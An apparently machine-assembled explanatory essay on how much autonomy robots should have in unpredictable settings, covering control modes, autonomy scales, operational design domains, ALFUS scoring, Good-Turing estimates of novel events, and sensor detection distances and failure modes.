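# How Much Autonomy Robots Should Have in Unpredictable Environments, and When People Should Keep Control

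## What is claimed, and what autonomy, supervision and teleoperation mean

Robots differ in how much they do without direction from a person. In a fenced factory cell, a welding arm can run for a whole shift with nobody steering it, because engineers have fixed where each part will lie and kept people out. A rescue team is more likely to drive a robot through a collapsed building from outside, watching through its cameras, because nobody knows what lies behind the next wall. Many engineers conclude from cases like these that a robot should work with high autonomy only where its environment is predictable, and that elsewhere a person should supervise or drive it.

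In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) define autonomy for their Stanford course as a robot's capacity to perceive its environment and pursue its objectives without direct outside guidance, particularly from human operators. An environment is predictable if designers know its possible events, and roughly how often they occur, well enough to design and test for them. They do not need to know what will happen next. For example, a lift's designers can list the buttons a passenger might press without knowing which one the passenger will choose.

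Li (2019), in *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, treated autonomy for repetitive tasks in fixed, simple environments as a solved problem, and autonomy in the changing real world as an extremely hard one. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, make much the same distinction. They write that factory robots already work with high autonomy, but that full autonomy is often impractical on a building site because shapes are uncertain, materials vary, and errors in perception and position add up. They also write that controlling a robot manually tires the operator mentally and scales poorly to jobs with several stages or two arms.

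### The control modes

The phrase "supervise the robot or drive it" covers several arrangements. The clearest way to tell them apart is by who senses, who decides and who acts.

| Mode | Sensing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The robot's sensors supply a picture, which a distant person interprets | The person | The robot follows the person's continuous commands |
| Shared control | Person and robot | Each decides part of the same task | Both contribute to the movement |
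| Remote assistance | The robot; a distant person looks when the robot asks | The robot, with the person's answer or suggestion | The robot |
| Supervised autonomy | The robot, while a person watches or is on call | The robot, unless the person intervenes | The robot, unless the person intervenes |
| Full autonomy | The robot | The robot, once it has a goal | The robot |

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes a kitchen robot with three autonomy settings that people control by gaze and brain signals. In the lowest setting, the user steers the robot with eye movements, selects objects by looking at them, and triggers each action through electrodes that record brain activity. In the middle setting, the robot drives to whichever landmark the user looks at, but the user still selects objects and gives commands. In the highest setting, the user chooses a food or drink,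 and the robot does all the driving and handling. A person still picks the goal in this setting, so "full" autonomy describes only how a robot carries out a goal.

Shared control needs a rule for combining two sets of commands. Chen and colleagues, whose two-armed robot drills, places brackets and fastens screws, use a weighted sum:

u = α·u_h + β·u_r, where α + β = 1

Here u_h is the command from the operator's hand controller and u_r is the command from the robot's own software. When α is one, the operator fully controls the arm, and when β is one, the software does. The team set the weights in advance for each stage of each skill, so the system does not adjust them as it works. If commands conflict, an emergency stop takes priority, followed by limits on force and workspace, the operator's override, and the robot's own plan. The operator can therefore correct the robot's path but cannot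 push the tool past the force and workspace limits in stages where they apply.

In the same system, the operator can choose teleoperation, shared control or autonomous execution for each skill. This also makes it an example of variable autonomy, a design in which control can pass between person and robot during a task.

Authors disagree about whether supervised autonomy is a form of teleoperation. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), a work on driving ground robots over rough terrain, counts it as the highest level of teleoperation, in which the robot does the main navigation and the operator sets policies and steps in for exceptions. Li separates it from teleoperation and divides it into levels. At the lowest, a person sets a target state and the robot adjusts only itself to reach it, as a car does under simple cruise control. At the highest, the robot performs as reliably as an expert and consults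 a human expert when it needs to. The name matters less than what the person has to do, because someone who is driving must pay attention continuously, while someone on call may be busy with something else when the robot needs help.

Remote assistance involves even less human control. A distant adviser might tell a stopped robotaxi which side of a parked lorry to pass, but the car would still steer and brake itself.

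### Automation and the scales of autonomy

A machine can run without a person and still have little autonomy. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) gives the driverless underground train as an example of automation, because the train only executes sequences that its designers fixed beforehand. Gammelli and colleagues make a similar distinction. They say automation often works by constraining the task or adding structure to the surroundings, so that the machine has no real decisions to make. A welding robot uses feedback to correct its movements, but engineers have designed the factory around it and anticipated the variations it will meet. An autonomous robot works under weaker assumptions about its surroundings and has to choose among courses of action.

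The best-known scales of autonomy mostly measure how little the person does, rather than autonomy itself. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reproduces the ten levels that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance. At level 5 it carries out a suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. Beer, Fisk and Rogers built a ten-level scale for robots in *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*. It runs from manual teleoperation to full autonomy and assigns sensing, planning and acting to the human, the robot or both. The engineering society SAE grades cars from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 5, where the car can drive in every situation that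 a human could.

Such scales mislead readers who take the number as a measure of what the machine can cope with. The underground train and a car crossing an unfamiliar city would both rank near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's list, because neither waits for human approval. Beer and colleagues note that earlier scales largely left out the task and the environment, and they advise designers to specify both before assigning a level. Their example is the Roomba robot vacuum, which cleans a flat floor on its own but cannot clean stairs. If the task includes emptying the dirt bin, the Roomba is only semi-autonomous.

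SAE's level 4 does take the environment into account, since the car drives itself in certain areas and in defined weather. Road-vehicle standards call such limits the operational design domain, or operating domain for short. But the level doesn't show how demanding the domain is, so a shuttle on one dry private road and a taxi in a crowded city can both be level 4. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) proposes also grading autonomy by the diversity of situations in which a system performs well enough without help.

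Treating autonomy as whatever the human does not do is also a problem. In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) reject the assumption that 90% human involvement leaves 10% for the robot. A swarm of drones, for example, can require a great deal from both its operator and its own software at once. Of the 500 papers Kim and colleagues reviewed, 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous robot", and another 235 defined it or implied a definition. They found that 178 of the papers used it for how little a human operator does. For clinical robots, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting four things separately: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the AI can recommend; how far the workflow runs without input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable.

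*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the company Wybe Labs, goes furthest in tying autonomy to a place. Its scheme "classifies grants, not robots", where each grant authorises one robot to do one class of task at one site. The level of autonomy is one axis, and the environment (controlled industrial site, certified institution or private household) is another. A good record in a hospital would not count as evidence for the same level of autonomy in a home. The proposed thresholds have not been validated empirically, but separating the axes seems sound. *ARC* also states that a robot's capability stays the same from site to site and only its permission changes. This is less convincing, because a Roomba at the foot of a staircase has lost capability as well.

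### The argument in steps

The case for keeping a person in control of a robot in an unpredictable environment has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Designers cannot list in advance the events that the robot will meet.
2. The robot's sensing and its models of the world fail on events that are not on the list.
3. Those failures are costly.
4. A person would handle the same events better.
5. Therefore a person should stay in control.

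Each premise can be checked for a particular robot in a particular place. Operating logs can show whether new kinds of event still occur after months of work or have become rare. Engineers can test the robot's sensing and models by introducing disturbances, meaning changes in the surroundings that its design or training did not allow for.

Two sources give general reasons to expect trouble in such tests. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, observes that AI may perform poorly on data that differ statistically from its training data. Beer and colleagues cite an analysis of failure logs from 2004 in which robots in the field failed about ten times as often as research robots. That figure is too old to describe current machines, and a higher failure rate does not by itself show that unlisted events caused the failures.

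The cost of failure depends on the task as much as on the surroundings. Beer and colleagues compare a robot that misses an obstacle with one that decides which medicine a patient should take, where a mistake could kill. Eide and Holt limit autonomy by the kind of contact a robot has with people, so predictable surroundings alone do not justify high autonomy. A robot that gives physical assistance, for example, could have at most supervised autonomy with live supervision, even in the most controlled class of environment.

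Authors most often assume that a person would do better. Li writes that supervised autonomy is needed because human experts' opinions are "the gold standard". Xu expects that AI alone will be unable to handle many complex or unfamiliar situations in the foreseeable future, and concludes that human involvement will remain necessary. Chen and colleagues reserve the top layer of their design for the operator to keep "the irreplaceable strengths of human cognition". None of these starting points for design is a measured result, though they may well be right.

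A fair measurement would also have to compare the robot with the person who would control it, under the conditions that person would face. An experienced builder standing in front of a damaged wall probably understands it better than a robot does. A remote operator sees the wall through a camera, perhaps after a delay and perhaps while minding other machines, and could do worse than the robot even if the builder would do better. When a planetary rover is too far away for timely control, even a skilled operator's command would arrive too late to prevent a fall.

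Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is ambiguous. "In control" could mean driving the robot continuously or being available when it asks for help, and the premises do not support one meaning over the other.

### Autonomy where it is hardest to trust

The claim is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of autonomy. Gammelli and colleagues describe a production line as "designed to admit no surprises", with supervisors to step in on the rare occasions when one occurs. Self-driving cars, drones and legged robots, however, inevitably meet new situations. They argue that these robots must be able to react and replan by themselves, because designers cannot specify every situation in advance and the robots cannot rely on continuous human supervision to resolve each one. Their argument starts from the same premise as the argument for human control but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.

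Read strictly, the claim therefore allows autonomy where plain automation might be enough, but not where fixed routines fail. Beer and colleagues write that a service robot may need more autonomy in surroundings that keep changing, but that many complex tasks may need a human supervisor because nobody can anticipate everything.

The two positions are compatible, since needing an ability is not evidence of having it. If the radio link to a robot in a collapsed building drops, the robot's ability to find its own way out becomes much more valuable but no more reliable. Evidence that this ability works across the range of conditions in such buildings would justify relying on it, and that range can be wide but still known.

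Shneiderman questions whether designers have to choose at all. He puts human control and computer automation on separate axes and argues that good design can often achieve a high level of both. His most detailed example is pain relief after surgery:

- A drip that delivers a fixed amount of morphine has little automation and gives the patient little control.
- A machine that sets doses from body sensors has more automation, but it cannot assess the pain the patient feels.
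- A trigger that the patient squeezes gives control, and a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes between doses guards against overdose.
- The design he prefers keeps the trigger, uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose, and adds a hospital control centre that monitors hundreds of devices.

He partly agrees with the claim when tasks are predictable. In his scheme, well-understood tasks, such as changing gear or controlling skids on normal highways, have high automation and low human control. For complex, poorly understood tasks in varying conditions, he wants more human control without less automation. Chen and colleagues' robot shows how far the two can be combined in practice. Its formula for blending commands gives the operator more weight only by giving the software less. Across the whole task the trade-off is less strict, because the operator can choose the goal and correct the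 path while the software regulates the force of contact.

Shneiderman supports the framework with examples, not performance measurements, and he calls for objective measures of control and autonomy. Several of his examples, such as thermostats and phone cameras, give the user time to look at the result and correct it, which robots often do not.

He makes an exception for devices that have to act before anyone could intervene, such as airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. These combine high automation with low human control, and he says they require extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. The road around a car may be unpredictable, but its airbag has to recognise only one kind of event, which engineers can test thoroughly. Control can be divided in the same way within a single robot. An operator who steers through rubble by camera may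 still want the robot to brake by itself at an edge, because by the time the edge appears on the screen the robot may already be over it.

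## How to judge how unpredictable an environment is

The argument for human control begins with the premise that designers cannot list in advance the events a robot will meet. To check this for a particular site, an engineer has to ask what makes the site unpredictable, because people use the word for at least four different properties:

- Variety means that the site presents many kinds of situation. A warehouse arm may have to pick any of 50,000 products, but if every product is in the catalogue and lies still in full view, variety is the only difficulty.
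- Change means that things move while the robot acts. An arm that lifts identical boxes off a belt of varying speed has to keep up with the belt, but it meets only one kind of situation and can see all of it.
- Hidden state means that something important is out of sight. A robot drilling identical wall panels may hit a cable that no camera can show. Nothing moves, and the builders know that roughly one panel in ten contains a cable.
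- Novelty means that an event occurs of a kind nobody has recorded. A patrol robot might travel the same empty corridor for two years and then find a ceiling tile on the floor. The tile lies still in plain view, but it is not on anyone's list.

Only novelty directly makes an environment less predictable. Designers can list and test for everything in the warehouse, belt and wall-panel examples, although a badly designed robot could still fail in any of them.

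Each property also needs a different remedy. More test cases help with variety, faster reactions help with change, and a cable detector would solve the wall panel problem. None of these would necessarily help with the ceiling tile, where the robot needs a safe way to stop or someone to ask. Real sites usually combine several of these properties. For example, a child hidden behind a parked van may run into the road, but engineers know about such events and can test for them.

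### Writing an operating domain

A practical first step is to write down the conditions in which the robot is meant to work alone. For automated driving, the current standard for doing so is ISO 34503, published by the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2023). It has three top-level categories:

- Scenery elements are the fixed parts of the surroundings, such as lanes, junctions, signs and road surfaces. Traffic lights and movable bridges belong here as well, even though they change.
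- Environmental conditions include weather, particles in the air, lighting and connectivity.
- Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

Each attribute needs a limit that different people would apply in the same way, such as a maximum rainfall in millimetres per hour rather than "no heavy rain". The writer also has to decide how to treat conditions that the description leaves out. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) explains the two options. A restrictive description excludes everything it does not mention, and a permissive one includes it, so a vehicle is allowed to drive in snow if a permissive description omits snow.

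ISO distinguishes between the conditions a vehicle is designed for, the conditions at the place where it will work, and the conditions around it at a given moment. Engineers can compare the design conditions with those at the site before deployment. During a trip, the vehicle or its operator has to compare the design conditions with the current ones. ASAM (2025), an association that writes standards for vehicle development, has released a format called OpenODD for exchanging descriptions of all three between software tools.

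ISO accepts that no practical definition will cover every attribute or occurrence at the place of deployment. It therefore calls for a clear boundary and for fallback manoeuvres when the vehicle crosses it. But the ISO standard doesn't set requirements for monitoring the attributes. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) offers a mathematical model of the domain as a basis for this monitoring.

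A monitor needs a sensor, a map or a forecast to supply the current value of each attribute, and the fallback starts when a value goes outside its limit. The monitor checks only the attributes on the list, so it can miss other hazards. A sofa lying in the road, for example, would not violate any limit on rainfall, light or road type. Some robots therefore also run software that flags unfamiliar situations.

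Operating domains may soon matter more in law. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) circulated a draft regulation on approving vehicles with automated driving systems. It will be adopted unless more than a fifth of participating countries object within six months. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers operating domains, among other subjects.

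### The same exercise for a tractor

The idea has spread beyond roads. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes work on an "operational envelope" for ships. Felske and colleagues apply the idea to farm machines, using a hypothetical tractor that breaks up the soil after harvest. The limits they set are illustrative, but the procedure is useful.

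They begin with a loose description: the tractor works day and night on any European field with stubble up to 15 cm high, provided there is no rain, snow or hail. They then test this description against invented scenarios. They add a limit on slope after considering a field in the foothills of the Alps, exclude snow and frozen ground after considering a snow-covered field, and add a limit on visibility after considering dense fog in Denmark. They also narrow Europe to Germany because collecting data on conditions across Europe would be too complex.

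The resulting limits differ a great deal in how easily anyone could check them:

| Condition | Limit in the example | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Fields in Germany | Satellite position and a stored field boundary |
| Slope | Up to 10% | An elevation map before the job and a tilt sensor during it |
| Ground | No snow or frost | An operator's inspection |
| Visibility | At least 50 m | Whether the sensors can still pick out a marker at 50 m |
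| People | Under 2 m tall | None that the tractor could rely on |

Felske and colleagues exclude people 2 m or taller from the tractor's operating domain because the imagined software might classify them as trees. This limit would not protect anyone, because a tall person can still walk into the field, and a tractor that mistakes the person for a tree cannot detect that it has left its domain. A limit is useful only if the robot or its operator can detect a violation, or if something else prevents one.

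How much a visibility limit achieves depends on the machine's speed. Felske and colleagues note that farm machines typically work at 20 km/h or less and can stop within a short distance. At 20 km/h a tractor takes nine seconds to cover 50 m, whereas a car at 100 km/h takes less than two. A limit that gives the tractor ample time to stop could therefore be useless for the car.

Farm work also changes the field. In a second example, a wheat harvest, the crop is 40 to 60 cm high before the machine passes and 5 to 25 cm afterwards, so the domain has to include both states. A tractor working nearby may also raise enough dust to blind the harvester's sensors, even in clear weather. The team therefore adds a limit on dense dust.

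### Scoring the environment with ALFUS

An operating domain lists conditions but doesn't show how hard they are to cope with. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on a scoring method in 2003. Huang, Messina and Albus report in *Autonomy Level Specification for Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles* that participants in its first workshop did not want to rate washing machines as highly autonomous. Washing machines, like the driverless underground train, run without a person, but that was not enough to count as high autonomy.

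The resulting framework is called ALFUS, short for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) set it out in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, with three axes:

- Mission complexity covers matters such as the number of subtasks, the collaboration required and the amount of planning during the job.
- Environmental complexity covers the difficulty of the surroundings.
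- Human independence covers how little the robot needs from people, including the share of the mission during which an operator interacts with it.

The central measure of environmental complexity is the solution ratio, which is the number of choices open to the robot divided by the number that would meet its objective. On a flat, empty field, every direction may be acceptable, so the ratio is 1. If only two of eight directions are acceptable, the ratio is 4, and if none are, it is infinite. Because a railway and a tunnel through rubble can both have a ratio of 1, Huang and colleagues add a rating for how difficult the correct choice is to carry out. For example, they would rate a bridge only 5% wider than the robot as "highly restrictive".

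Other measures cover variability (how fast, how much and in what pattern conditions change) and observability (how many features the robot recognises and how accurately). These correspond fairly well to change and hidden state. The solution ratio measures difficulty more than unpredictability, since a maze that never changes could score badly while an open field with an occasional stray cow would usually score well.

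Evaluators split the mission into subtasks, score each one and combine the scores, usually with a weighted average. A reference table runs from 0 for a static, simple environment to 10 for one with the most change, risk and uncertainty and the smallest margin for error.

Huang and colleagues prefer to report all three axis scores, because a single index would probably be too simple. They give three sets of scores that all add up to 15:

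| Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 |

A robot with the middle set of scores does simple jobs in a moderately hard environment with little help, while one with the last set does complex jobs in an easy environment. Adding the scores would hide this difference. Separate scores also let a buyer compare what a job requires with what a robot can do on each axis. Huang and colleagues suggest that risk grows with the gap between the two, but they present this as a postulate, not a finding.

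Much of the scoring depends on judgement. The scale for the solution ratio is "to be defined", as are the speeds that count as slow, medium or fast change. Evaluators must choose how large an area to consider when they count a robot's options. They must also decide whether a difficulty belongs to the mission or the environment, since the two overlap. The score also depends on the robot, because a large one may cross a ditch easily but not fit on a narrow bridge.

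There is also no settled way to combine the scores. Huang and colleagues warn that an average can hide a critical weakness, such as poor perception in a robot meant to carry out complex behaviour, in which case the lowest score may be the right one to use. In their example of a scoring tool, a subtask has scores of 6 and 8 with weights of 1 and 1.2, and the composite is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. Dividing by the sum of the weights would give 7.1. With the same weights, the tool's formula would turn two scores of 10 into an 11 on a ten-point scale. Huang and colleagues recommend using only weights of zero or one until better guidelines exist.

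Two teams could reasonably give the same site different ALFUS scores, and none of the ALFUS environmental measures estimates how often a new kind of event will occur. ALFUS is therefore most useful as a checklist and as a reason to assess each axis separately.

### Estimating novelty from a log

A robot's log can supply such an estimate. Suppose a delivery robot has recorded 2,000 events, and its operators have sorted them into kinds such as "blocked kerb" and "dog approaches". Forty of those kinds occur exactly once. The Good-Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and which also bears Alan Turing's name, gives:

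chance that the next event is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen once / all events = 40 / 2,000 = 2%

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains the setting with an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws balls, putting each one back, and wants to know the chance that the next will be a colour not yet drawn.

We can learn about the kinds of event missing from the log from the kinds already in it. If we remove one event at a time, the removed event would be new to the remaining 1,999 only if its kind occurs once in the log. That is true of 40 of the 2,000 events, or 2%.

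If a kind of event has probability p, the chance that it is absent from n events is (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected chance that the next event is of an unseen kind is therefore the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all kinds. The expected value of the Good-Turing estimate is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Each term in the first sum is the matching term in the second multiplied by (1 − p), which is almost 1 for a rare kind.

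*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the rule's worst-case mean squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, where n is the number of events. For 2,000 events, this is a typical error of about 1.8 percentage points, nearly as large as the 2% estimate. The error here is probably much smaller, because the worst case involves far more than 40 kinds of event seen only once. Operators should still read the result as "a few per cent", not exactly 2%.

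The estimate also depends on several assumptions:

- The events are independent. If one storm produces thirty reports of fallen branches, that kind no longer counts as seen once, although it has occurred on only one day. Clusters like this can make the estimate too low, and counting each storm as a single event helps.
- The log is complete. If staff record only the events that caused trouble, the estimate describes only those.
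- The kinds are fixed and sensible. Dividing "dog approaches" by breed would create many more one-off kinds and raise the estimate.
- The next event comes from the same mixture of events as the log.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show how much the choice of categories matters. They sorted movement data from two people wearing sensors into 14 activities. Adding sensor tilt gave 44 categories, and adding intensity of movement gave 78. Each time the categories became finer, a larger share of the data fell into categories with few samples.

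Pal and colleagues also report that about 95% of events belong to kinds with fewer than five examples, both in data from wearable sensors and in a set of 275 hospital admissions. This percentage is not the chance that the next event will be new. They treat the match between the two datasets as evidence of a general property of machine learning in use. That seems too strong, because any small dataset will look thinly sampled if its events are sorted into enough kinds.

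The formula assumes that the next event will resemble those in the log, and that assumption fails when the site changes. On a building site, 2,000 events logged while workers were pouring concrete describe only that phase. When electricians and plasterers arrive, the formula still gives 2%, but the real chance of something new could be many times higher. A new season, another district or a software update that sends the robot along different routes can have the same effect. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) relies on a similar condition. It estimates how often traffic scenarios occur by counting them in driving data, which must come from the conditions that the operating domain specifies.

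Repeating the calculation as the log grows is more informative than doing it once. If the log reaches 20,000 events and still has about 40 one-off kinds, the estimate falls to 0.2%, and the list of events is nearly complete for practical purposes. If it has 400 one-off kinds, the estimate is still 2%, so new kinds of event are no rarer after ten times as much experience. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if there is a long tail of rare hazards, finding enough of them before deployment may be unaffordable.

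The rule does not measure how much harm a new kind of event could cause. The event might be an unusual parcel or a person lying under the robot. At 100 events a day, a rate of 2% means about two new kinds of event daily, which could be tolerable for a slow robot that stops safely but unacceptable for a surgical robot.

### Making the environment more predictable

An owner can sometimes change a site instead of building a robot that can handle it. Felske and colleagues classify features that people can alter with finite effort as "scenery", and weather that nobody can reasonably alter as "environment". For example, a farmer can move a gate but has to wait for fog to clear.

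| Measure | What becomes more predictable | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fences | Fewer people, animals and vehicles enter | Construction, gates, inspection and lost access for everyone else |
| Markers | The robot can find its position and important objects | Installation, cleaning and replacement |
| Maps | The robot knows about fixed features before it sees them | Surveying, and updates whenever the site changes |
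| Fixed lighting | Objects look similar at all hours | Equipment, energy and glare for neighbours |
| Restricted hours | Fewer people and vehicles are about | Idle machines and delayed work |

The measures affect different properties. A fence mainly reduces change and variety, while a map shows the robot some of what it cannot see. ALFUS also treats markers and satellite positioning as making an environment less complex. No measure removes novelty completely, but something new has fewer ways to enter a site with one gate.

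Restricting a robot's hours requires no construction, but a robot that works eight hours a day instead of twenty-four has to recover its purchase price in a third of the working time. This could be especially expensive for a harvester, which has only a short season. Keeping a robotaxi off certain roads has a similar drawback, because some journeys are lost and others become longer.

The harvesting example includes several inexpensive measures. Trained staff first cut the strip around the edge of the field, which gives the harvester a clear boundary to detect. Other machines must keep a minimum distance, so the harvester does not have to predict their paths. People in the field must be inside a vehicle.

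That last rule fails in the scenarios Felske and colleagues imagine, which include a walker with a dog and a group of spectators under umbrellas. They conclude that the farmer cannot effectively keep people out under normal conditions, so they add people to the operating domain, and the harvester has to detect them. A rule that nobody can enforce does not reduce the sensing a robot needs, and even a site with a good fence needs a plan in case someone leaves the gate open.

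Owners can make most of these changes on land they control, such as a warehouse or a farm. A city cannot fence off its streets for one company's cars, and rescuers have no time to install markers in a collapsed building. Changing the site also changes which events occur, so operators should start a new log before estimating novelty again.

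## What a robot must be able to sense before it works alone

A robot can avoid only the hazards it detects in time, even if its designers have listed every hazard at the site. How early it has to detect them depends mainly on its speed.

### Detection distance

Suppose a robot moves at speed v towards an obstacle that is standing still. During a delay t, while the software processes the sensor data and the brakes begin to act, the robot covers a distance of v·t. It then slows at a constant rate a and covers another v²/(2a) before it stops. It therefore has to detect the obstacle at a distance of at least:

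d = v·t + v²/(2a)

With a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 5 m/s², this gives:

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s (walking pace) | 0.75 m | 0.2 m | About 1 m |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 7.5 m | 22.5 m | 30 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 15 m | 90 m | 105 m |

Doubling a car's speed from 15 to 30 m/s multiplies its stopping distance by 3.5, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. If packed snow reduces the deceleration to 2 m/s², a car at 15 m/s needs 64 m to stop instead of 30 m, and the snow may also shorten the range of the car's sensors.

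The robot has to detect obstacles reliably at this distance, and a sensor's maximum range is a poor guide to whether it can. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) uses recordings from a car with a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The lidar has a maximum range of 300 m and takes a reading every 0.2° horizontally and 0.1° vertically. At 105 m, neighbouring readings are about 37 cm apart horizontally and 18 cm vertically, so debris 15 cm high could lie between two rows of readings and go undetected.

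The formula also gives a speed limit for places where something blocks the view. Solving it for v gives:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

If a parked van leaves only 12 m of road visible, the safe speed is about 8.7 m/s (31 km/h). A sensor with a longer range would not raise this limit, although one mounted higher up might see over the van. A human driver with the same brakes and a reaction time of 1.5 s would have to slow to about 5.8 m/s (21 km/h).

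A touch sensor gives no warning before contact. With a delay of 0.1 s and the same deceleration, a robot arm travels about 3 cm after touching someone if it was moving at 0.25 m/s, and nearly 38 cm if it was moving at 1.5 m/s. Touch sensing alone is therefore adequate only for robots that are slow or too light to hurt anyone.

### Hazards that move

An oncoming hazard keeps approaching for as long as the robot takes to stop, which is t + v/a. If the hazard moves at speed w, the required distance becomes:

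d = v·t + v²/(2a) + w·(t + v/a)

A car at 15 m/s takes 3.5 s to stop and travels 30 m as it does. A cyclist riding towards it at 5 m/s covers 17.5 m in that time, so the car has to detect the cyclist when they are at least 47.5 m apart. For an oncoming car that holds a speed of 15 m/s, the detection distance rises to 82.5 m.

The car also needs a wider view to detect hazards from the side. At 30 m from a crossing point, it has its last chance to stop in time, and it will reach that point in two seconds if it doesn't brake. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s can cover 3 m in that time, so the car has to watch at least 3 m of pavement beside its lane. Braking for everyone on that strip would make the car useless in a busy street, so it also has to judge who is about to step out.

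In a static setting, a robot mostly has to know where it is and what is in its way. A setting with other people and vehicles adds several requirements:

- The robot has to track things, which means linking detections from one moment to the next and estimating speed and direction. If a cyclist passes behind a van, the robot should expect the cyclist to reappear.
- It has to predict what others will do, including how they will respond to the robot itself.
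- It has to update its information often enough, because a correct position may be wrong half a second later.
- It has to read signals that people have put up or are giving at that moment. A worker's raised hand can overrule a green light, and a row of cones can close a lane that is open on the map. A robot could detect every cone and still drive into the closure.

The slowest part of a robot's software can determine how quickly it reacts to an obstacle. Gammelli and colleagues give typical update rates for a drone: about 30 times a second for detecting objects, 2 for the three-dimensional map, 10 for planning a path and 200 for flight control. If the planner gets obstacle data only from the map, a new obstacle could take half a second to appear on the map and another tenth of a second to be included in a plan. At 15 m/s, the drone would fly 9 m in that time. If the planner also used detections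 directly, the delay would be about 0.13 s, or 2 m of flight.

Faults can add to this delay. Possenti and colleagues released software that inserts 94 kinds of simulated fault into sensor recordings, including late data. In their most severe setting, radar data arrive two seconds late. In that time, a car moving at 15 m/s travels 30 m, which is equal to its stopping distance.

### How each sensor fails

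Most of the camera, lidar and radar failures below appear in the catalogue by Possenti and colleagues, which does not cover touch or force.

| Sensor | What it measures | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light from the scene | Glare, darkness, fog, smoke, dust, raindrops or dirt on the lens, and surfaces with no visible texture |
| Lidar | The return of laser pulses | Fog, rain, snow, smoke and dust, which scatter the light; dark surfaces, which absorb it; glass and mirrors, which send it elsewhere |
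| Radar | Radio echoes | Water or dirt on its cover, interference from other radars, and reflective surroundings that create "ghost" objects; it also shows little detail |
| Touch sensor | Contact with a pad or bumper | Gaps between pads, wear, and objects too soft or light to trigger it |
| Force sensor | Load on a joint or tool | Temperature drift, a change of tool, or the arm's own acceleration, any of which can hide or imitate contact |

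Fog particularly impairs lidar because the light crosses it twice. Possenti and colleagues simulate this by multiplying the strength of a return from distance r by exp(−2σr), where σ is 3.912 divided by the visibility. When visibility is 50 m, the limit in the tractor example, a return from 30 m away has less than 1% of its clear-air strength. They use the formula to grade simulated fog, not to predict a lidar's range, and a sensitive lidar might still detect a return that weak.

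Murky water causes similar problems for underwater robots. *Localisation of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles (UUVs) in Complex and Confined Environments* (Watson, Duecker and Groves, 2020) reviewed robots for nuclear ponds, ship hulls, harbours, sewers and other confined places. Operators steered nearly all of them by hand, with at most a few aids such as automatic depth control. One obstacle to greater autonomy was that the robots could not determine their position in dark or cloudy water, or beside smooth walls.

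Watson and colleagues expected modern nuclear storage ponds to suit the highest level of autonomy, provided that engineers verified the robot's behaviour. An accident in a pond could be very serious, but conditions for sensing are good because the water is clear and well lit, and nothing moves. They expected old storage silos full of obstacles to remain under manual control.

A gradual fault can be harder to notice than a dead sensor. Vibration may slowly turn a camera relative to the lidar while both keep producing plausible data. An error of 1° shifts an object's apparent position by about half a metre at 30 m and by 1.8 m at 105 m, enough to make a car appear to be in the wrong lane. Some robots run a monitor that flags failing perception, but it needs something to compare the data with.

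### When a second sensor helps

Engineers often add sensors so that one can detect hazards that another misses. If a camera and a radar each miss 1% of hazards, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1 hazard in 10,000.

Now suppose that 2% of hazards occur in heavy snow, when each sensor misses 40% of them. Each sensor can still have an overall miss rate of 1%, but together they miss 16% of the hazards in snow. That is 0.32% of all hazards, or about one in 310, which is some 30 times the rate found by multiplying the two sensors' overall miss rates.

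Sensors that work on different physical principles are less likely to fail together. Low sun can blind two cameras but has no effect on radar. But one splash of mud can cover both a camera and a lidar, and a single power cut can disable everything. Possenti and colleagues also describe combinations of faults, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture, which condenses and scatters light. They inferred these combinations from single faults, so their list doesn't show how often the combinations occur.

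Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, measured how well software detects cars in real recordings from a camera, a lidar and a radar. They used average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the software misses cars or reports cars that are not there. Their best system scored as follows:

| Weather | Score |
|---|---|
| Normal | 82.0 |
| Overcast | 88.2 |
| Fog | 93.9 |
| Rain | 82.6 |
| Sleet | 63.0 |
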